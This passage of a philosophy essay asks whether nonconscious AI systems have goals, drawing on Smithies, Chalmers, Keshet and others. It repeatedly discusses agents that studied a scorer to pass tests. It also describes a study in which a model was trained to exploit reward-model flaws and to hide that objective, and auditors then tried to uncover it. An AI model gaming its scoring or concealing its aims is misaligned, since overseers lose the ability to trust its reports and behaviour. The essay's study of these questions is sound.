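Declan Smithies reaches a similar conclusion about machine goals without claiming that content depends on consciousness. In *The mental lives of zombies* (2012), he asks whether there could be a *cognitive zombie*, a creature capable of cognition but not of consciousness. Searle thinks there couldn't, because none of its states would be about anything. Smithies agrees that cognitive zombies are impossible, but he sees good empirical reasons to doubt Searle's explanation and instead connects cognition with consciousness through rationality.

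Beliefs and desires do more than represent things. They can be reasonable or unreasonable, and they can give a person reasons for other beliefs and for actions. The states in early vision that make one line in the Ponzo illusion look longer may represent distances, but nobody is being unreasonable when the line goes on looking longer after she has measured it. Marasoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, quotes the argument that Smithies gives, which we can paraphrase as follows:

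1. If a state with content plays a rational role, its owner can become aware of it by introspection.
2. Any state that its owner can become aware of by introspection is either conscious or is the state it is because of its relations to consciousness.
3. So any state with content that plays a rational role is either conscious or is the state it is because of its relations to consciousness.

If this is right, a nonconscious agent might have a state that is really about the scorer and guides its actions. But the state would play no rational role, so it would not be a desire to understand the scorer. METR would be right about what the state represents, but the state would not, strictly speaking, be a motive.

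Marasoiu finds the claim about introspection and consciousness fairly harmless. He says biased beliefs are harder to classify, but that surely nobody would deny the bare possibility of becoming aware of one by introspection. Anna's desire is a harder case of the same kind. It combines with her beliefs as a reasonable desire would, leading her to refuse a job that would put her father's approval out of reach, but she has looked for it and found nothing. If a state must be easy for its owner to find in order to play a rational role, Smithies's argument excludes Anna's desire along with the agents' motive. If a bare possibility is enough, Smithies needs to say what makes it possible for Anna to find her desire. Searle had the same difficulty with "potentially conscious".

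The agents also cause trouble for the argument because they generate statements about what they are trying to do. Suppose such a statement accurately describes a state that is guiding the agent. If introspection were only the ability to report one's own states accurately, a nonconscious agent could introspect, and introspection would not always involve some relation to consciousness. Smithies therefore needs introspection to be more than accurate reporting. That is plausible, but critics of his view will suspect that the additional requirement is consciousness itself.

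Smithies and Weiss give a separate argument about desire in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. On their account, a person who wants something is disposed to feel attracted to the prospect of getting it or averse to the prospect of not getting it. These feelings give her reasons to act because of what they are like, and a desire gives her reasons only insofar as it is a disposition to have such feelings. Anna may never feel a wish for approval as such, but the prospect of her father changing the subject plausibly repels her, and that feeling would give her a reason to do better work. A nonconscious agent has no such feelings, so its state may cause it to study the scorer, but on this account it has no reason to.

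Smithies's view resembles Pautz's in holding that consciousness gives us reasons and that reasons matter for desire. But Pautz uses this connection to explain why beliefs and desires have the contents they do, while Smithies allows that some states have content without it. On Smithies's view, a machine that is not conscious could therefore represent the world in great detail without having any desires.

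Smithies accepts nonconscious representation because it is part of our best scientific theories. In *Book Symposium*, a discussion of Smithies's later book, Raleigh wonders whether the same motivation would also support saying that zombies are rational. The question is pressing for AI. If researchers could best explain an agent's behaviour by supposing that it weighed evidence and chose sensible means to its ends, then by Smithies's own standard this would seem to be some reason to think that it did. Smithies could reply that scientists need only suppose that the agent behaves *as if* it responded to reasons. But Searle gives the same reply about representation, and Smithies doesn't accept it there. He needs some reason why it works only for rationality, and he is most likely to find one in his account of feelings as the source of reasons.

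### Do language models have only derived content?

Recent writers on language models often reach the same conclusion as the phenomenal intentionality theory without relying on it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the apparent intentionality of these models is "derived rather than intrinsic". Keshet calls intentionality intrinsic when a state has meaning for the subject who is in it. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because it never took the room to be at any temperature.

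Keshet notes that a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a procedure then selects one, sometimes partly at random. He says this randomness does not make the selection a choice. He also argues that training rewards a model for matching statistical regularities in language, not for grasping meanings or truths. He thinks models that also process images have the same limitation, because they still rely mainly on associations in text.

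Keshet is right that a random selection isn't a decision. His argument from training is weaker, because what a process rewards doesn't determine what it produces. Natural selection favoured animals that had more young, yet it produced some that could recognise rabbits. He also says that derived intentionality is whatever outside observers, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system. On this definition, Anna's remark about what her thermostat wants would give the thermostat derived content, though the example is usually meant to show that it has none. We therefore can't tell from the word "derived", in Keshet's sense, whether METR discovered something about the agents or merely described them in a useful way.

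*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further. It places meaning in a conversation with a language model "exclusively on the human side", and attributes this to what it takes to participate in a *language game*, Wittgenstein's term for the use of language within a shared activity, rather than to the limits of present technology. This is a stronger claim than the phenomenal intentionality theory makes about actual states. It also rests on accountability to shared rules rather than on experience, so an argument that traces content to consciousness doesn't automatically support it.

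A model's words might also be about things even though the model has no mental states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's proposal to apply Ruth Millikan's theory of language to these models. On this theory, words have functions, and some perform their functions by corresponding to things in the world. Grindrod argues that language models use this correspondence when they produce words, so their words are about things. The paper replies that even if he is right, this doesn't show that a model uses the correspondence intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

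This is a useful warning about METR's evidence. An agent may generate a sentence that is about the scorer in every sense that a sentence in a book is about something, but that doesn't settle whether the agent has a goal that concerns the scorer. The agents' actions matter too. If an agent generated sentences about the scorer but did nothing that would reveal how the scorer worked, we would have little reason to ascribe the motive.

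Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived content. He starts from the difference between memorising and knowing. A table of products needs another entry for each new multiplication, but a short set of rules can multiply numbers of any length. Choi defines a system's *intelligence density* as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. As the range of problems grows, this density shrinks towards zero for the table and grows without limit for the rules. Choi says that a system whose density grows in this way knows its domain.

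He then identifies intentionality with having such a general procedure. A competent questioner can detect the procedure from a system's answers, but her judgement doesn't create it, whereas the judgement of Kriegel's interpreter would. Choi thinks that brains and language models can both have general procedures, so he sees no reason to call the brain's content original and the model's derived. He presents this as an alternative to Searle's view, not a refutation of it, and he sets consciousness aside.

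Someone who believes in phenomenal intentionality will ask how the procedure gets a definite content. On Choi's account, an answer is correct only relative to a specified domain. The right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 if the domain is addition but 5 if it is quus, and he says that puzzles like Kripke's disappear once the domain is specified. But if people have to specify it, the system seems to get its content from them after all. Choi could answer that the procedure itself reveals the domain, since a system that reliably gives 125 is adding. That seems right for most practical purposes, though it revives the argument about whether finite behaviour can ever settle the finest distinctions.

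Even if Choi is right about content, he gives us no reason to think that a system wants anything. He says that his measure doesn't require anyone to specify a system's goals. On his account, a pocket calculator running a general rule for multiplication would know multiplication, but we wouldn't say that it wanted to multiply. His general procedures do include a step that compares the current state with a goal to decide when to stop, but a thermostat has a step like that too. Anyone who thinks METR's agents really wanted to understand the scorer still has to say what makes a state a goal, which theories of desire based on function or reward were meant to explain.

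## The case that nonconscious AI systems have goals of their own

Anyone who thinks METR's agents wanted to understand the scorer has to explain what made one of their states a goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an answer that doesn't mention experience. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The network theorist's rule for Anna was similar but also required her to feel settled once she thought she had what she wanted. By Chalmers's rule, the agents wanted to pass the test, because their actions would have helped them pass if their beliefs about the scorer had been true. By the same rule, they also wanted to understand the scorer as a means to passing.

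Many philosophers would object that nothing without a mind has beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids the dispute by pointing out that engineers already speak of a system's models and goals, and that these words don't usually imply a mind. He suggests defining "generalized" attitudes in the same way. Even a thermostat would then have them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Searle could accept this, since Chalmers doesn't say that a thermostat wants things in the sense that Anna does.

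For chatbots, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, whether or not the desire is genuine. According to the Simons Foundation's announcement of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the bearer of these states is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not an abstract model or a piece of hardware. This helps with the question of whose motive METR found. If each agent had its own thread of memory, there were hundreds of quasi-agents, and many of them could each have had a quasi-desire with the same content.

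Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that terms like "quasi-desire" hide an important difference. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. But Congdon feels that a large language model differs from ELIZA in kind, not just in degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether such a model has quasi-beliefs or actual ones.

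Some of the difference between ELIZA and a current language model shows in their behavior. If a user had told ELIZA that she would answer only questions in French, it would have continued in English, whereas a current language model would probably switch. ELIZA's behavior doesn't depend on anything we could call beliefs about how to get an answer. A thermostat's behavior doesn't depend on beliefs either, so knowing only that a system has "quasi-desires" tells us little about how it will behave in new circumstances.

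### Looking for goals inside a machine

Chalmers wants researchers to look for goals in a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. He takes the idea from David Lewis, who imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody knows that much about a person, but engineers can inspect every number in an AI model and rerun it under altered conditions. This puts them much closer than Anna's sister to the position of Kriegel's ideal interpreter. Chalmers hopes that they will eventually build a "thought logging" program that lists a system's goals and judgements over time. In his simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and so acquires the goal of moving it there.

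Listing the concepts active in a system would not be enough to identify its goals. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, since a system can believe that banks often refuse loans to a certain group without having this as a goal.

Researchers have had more success with states like beliefs. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a neural network on the board game Othello and then trained a second program to work out where the pieces were from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity so that it encoded a white piece instead of a black one, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represented the board and guided the moves.

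Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend such methods to goals. For example, researchers found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was sycophantic. He points out that the feature may correspond to a trait rather than a goal of flattering people, since a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A neuroscientist would have the same trouble with Anna, because a brain state that was active whenever she phoned her father might be a desire for his approval or part of a habit.

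### Whether a model's words borrow all their meaning

Perhaps we don't need goals to explain what language models do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they call *bibliotechnism*, on which language models, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If this is right, any meaning in the models' words must come from people's words.

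Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view. If a loose page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes connects it with what the biographer wrote. Sentences that nobody has written before are harder to explain. Suppose a program that picks single words at random happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They think that the words have meaning but the string as a whole does not, just as sand dunes that wind has blown into the shape of a sentence have no meaning. But a program that replaces "Shakespeare" in a human sentence with "Barack Obama" produces a new sentence that is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They think that language models also preserve the intelligibility of their training text. A model trained on gibberish would presumably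 generate gibberish.

This account allows the sentences in METR's transcripts to be about a scorer even if the agents had no motives at all. But it has trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald also expect that models could draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, though they don't test this.

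A defender of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply them. Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training could do the task well enough for their words to have an equal claim to meaning.
- So might the model's designers. But one team might build a model to hold conversations, and another might build the same model merely to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model generated meaningful text.
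- The person who wrote the prompt might intend the name to refer to whoever the description fits. But the same prompt could come from a random process, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but readers can also make sense of dunes that look like writing.

Another possibility is that "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever the words around it describe, since those words have borrowed meaning. Bourget similarly says that a thought about the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes is about H₂O. To test this, suppose the description contained a mistake and fitted nobody, but the model would still have answered "Robespierre" when asked for the real name. If "Marion Starlight" would still refer to him, the description can't be the whole explanation. It may seem that the name would still refer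 to him, but someone who doubts that the model has intentions can reply that it would refer to no one.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. They draw on interpretationism, the view held by Dennett and Davidson that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing so explains its behaviour well. On this view, an apple doesn't fall because it wants to reach the ground, since explaining its fall by gravity gives better predictions in a wide range of situations. But we can say that someone buys coffee because she wants it, since an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated without being enough of an improvement. Lederman and Mahowald don't try to prove interpretationism, but they say that anyone who finds it at all credible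 should become somewhat more confident that language models have desires.

The argument is good evidence against bibliotechnism for people who accept that starting point, but it doesn't show that any of a model's content is original. Lederman and Mahowald call meaning "basic" when it comes directly from something with beliefs, desires and intentions. They note that, according to interpretationism, people have these states because the states explain what they do and would do, not because of their conscious experience. But an interpretation theory can include consciousness, as Kriegel's does. Kriegel could agree that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, and add that the intention gets its content from an ideal interpreter's conscious thought.

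### Starting with what chatbots do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start with what they think anyone can see. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They say they are far more confident of this observation than of any of their own philosophical arguments, and they think philosophers should start from it rather than choose a theory of content and then ask whether machines satisfy it. They add assumptions about how such abilities go together with other mental states, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires as well as understanding.

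They are right that we can't infer that a language model only predicts text from the fact that it predicts text, just as Michael Jordan was a basketball player but not only that. This answers many popular dismissals of language models, but it doesn't answer the objection from the phenomenal intentionality theory, which relies on the model's lack of consciousness and makes no claim about how the model works.

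Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT wants to answer people's questions. To the objection that this goal belongs to the people who trained it, they reply that parents instil many of their children's interests, which are still the children's own. Anna presumably acquired her interest in bridges from her father, but it is still hers. They add that a model can choose a goal. If ChatGPT is given a chess position and asked to decide whether to play to win or to lose, it can choose and then play accordingly.

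The weak point is the observation itself. Cappelen and Dever claim that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but not with current models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that better performance might make the same illusion stronger. We do observe that ChatGPT generates a correct and relevant answer, but Cappelen and Dever's opponents dispute whether this amounts to understanding. They can use the word "answer" without conceding the point, as they do when they say that a calculator gives the right answer.

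Others defend machine desires on more conventional grounds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleological theories of representation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats our everyday habit of ascribing mental states as a reason to credit language models with undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, though this reason can be overridden by other evidence. It recommends more caution about consciousness. This compromise is sensible for someone who thinks desire is less demanding than consciousness. But if Pitt is right, a desire with content has to be conscious, so anyone who is cautious about ascribing consciousness to language models should be equally cautious about ascribing desires to them.

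### An objective that a model was trained to hide

Cappelen and Dever also asked Claude what it wanted, and it listed things such as understanding users and correcting its mistakes. An experiment at Anthropic gives a reason not to rely on such answers and is also the closest parallel to Anna's case.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model was trained to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have flaws, so an answer can get a high score without being good. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing fifty-two supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal its objective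 when asked.

The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about. Habit could explain why it added chocolate to recipes, if training had rewarded that, but not why it did things that training had never rewarded. Its behaviour depended on what the documents had taught it about reward models, just as Anna would start looking for timber projects if she learned that her father admired timber bridges. The experiments with masked coins provided no such evidence.

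Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, without being told its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. This is roughly the difference between knowing Anna's childhood and brain in detail and only being able to ask her what she wants.

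The two denials have different origins, however. Anna looked for a wish and didn't find one, whereas the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. The experiment shows that a system's statements about its aims can fail to match what guides its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system has looked for its own aims and failed to find them.

The objective was more than a useful description, though it may have been a disposition rather than a goal with content. A report that the model was fond of chocolate would have been wrong, because it would have failed to predict what the model did outside cooking. The researchers could also check each report against the objective they had tried to instil, and nobody has such a check on what Anna wants. But the check only covers what the researchers intended, and training can produce something else.

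The model was clearly disposed to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. On Chalmers's rule, having the goal in the undemanding sense is just having such a disposition. A teleological theorist can add that training preserved the state behind this behaviour because it led to high scores, so the state's function is to get high scores.

But the model's goal may not have been to get high scores. It may instead have tended to behave as it had learned to expect a language model to behave. Researchers could test this by training it on further documents about a flaw that reward models have but that language models never exploit. If the model exploited the flaw, that would suggest its goal was to get high scores, and if it didn't, that would suggest it was conforming to what it had read about models like itself. Experiments can therefore help determine what the objective was for,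 at least when the possible answers differ this much.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept that something in the model directed its answers and that three teams found out what it did. A lock's pins match the shape of one key, but the lock isn't about the key. The defender will say that the model's internal structure may likewise be suited to getting high scores without being about scores *for the model*.

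This reply is a fair answer to anyone who infers original content from the teams' success. It does much less to distinguish the model's case from Anna's, because she also finds nothing about approval when she looks for what moves her. The defender has to appeal to her conscious states and explain how they give her unconscious desire its content. The reply also doesn't rule out derived content. Unlike METR's agents, this model had an objective that people wanted it to have, so its content could come from their intentions, as the content of a thermostat's dial does.

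### What depends on the answer

An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do in untested situations. Suppose the model gives patients bad advice whenever it has learned that reward models score such advice highly. The engineer can predict this by ascribing to the model the goal of getting high scores, whether that goal has original, derived or only as-if content. Pitt and Chalmers would make the same prediction. So even if the model doesn't really want anything, that is no reason to relax oversight.

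The engineer does need the ascription to be reliable, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems may have contents that no human word fits. They cite Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe the units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. One unit seemed to respond to truth, skin or sun, and the descriptions captured much of what a unit did for only a small fraction of units. Cappelen and Dever warn that this doesn't straightforwardly show alien content. But if no human word fit a system's goals, "it wants high scores" might be only the nearest English phrase, and a prediction based on it could go wrong in the unfamiliar situations that worry the engineer.

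To get from a system's goals to its interests, Cappelen and Dever add the premise that how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals. They infer that, by default, deleting ChatGPT or training it on misinformation would make things worse for it. One objection is that nothing changes for a model when it fails. They reply that a person's life can go better or worse after her death, as her projects succeed or fail. Anna's case gives this some support. If her father tells his old friend how proud he is of her, it seems possible that her life has gone a little better, though she never finds out.

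But Anna has cared about many things and felt it, unlike a model that was never conscious. Someone could hold that only a being who has sometimes felt something can benefit from anything, and that such a being can benefit even from success it doesn't feel. A theory of content doesn't settle this claim about interests. Content is certainly not enough for interests, since the shopping list has content and nothing is good or bad for it. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that a model's wellbeing might be so slight that almost no benefit to it could justify even a moderate harm to a person.

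Responsibility also requires more than a goal. Keshet argues that we can hold someone responsible only for actions she can regard as her own and answer for, which is why we don't blame a person for harm she causes during an epileptic seizure. He thinks language models can't do this because they lack intrinsic intentionality, so responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them. His conclusion could be right even if language models do have intrinsic intentionality, since a dog really wants the meat on the table, but we don't hold it morally responsible for stealing it. Unlike the dog, Anna can answer for refusing a better-paid job, even though she can't acknowledge the desire behind her refusal.

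In their experiment, Marks and colleagues deliberately gave the model its objective, so they were clearly responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign in METR's case, because presumably nobody wanted the agents to study the scorer. Even so, a developer can be responsible for failing to guard against a motive it didn't intend, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite.
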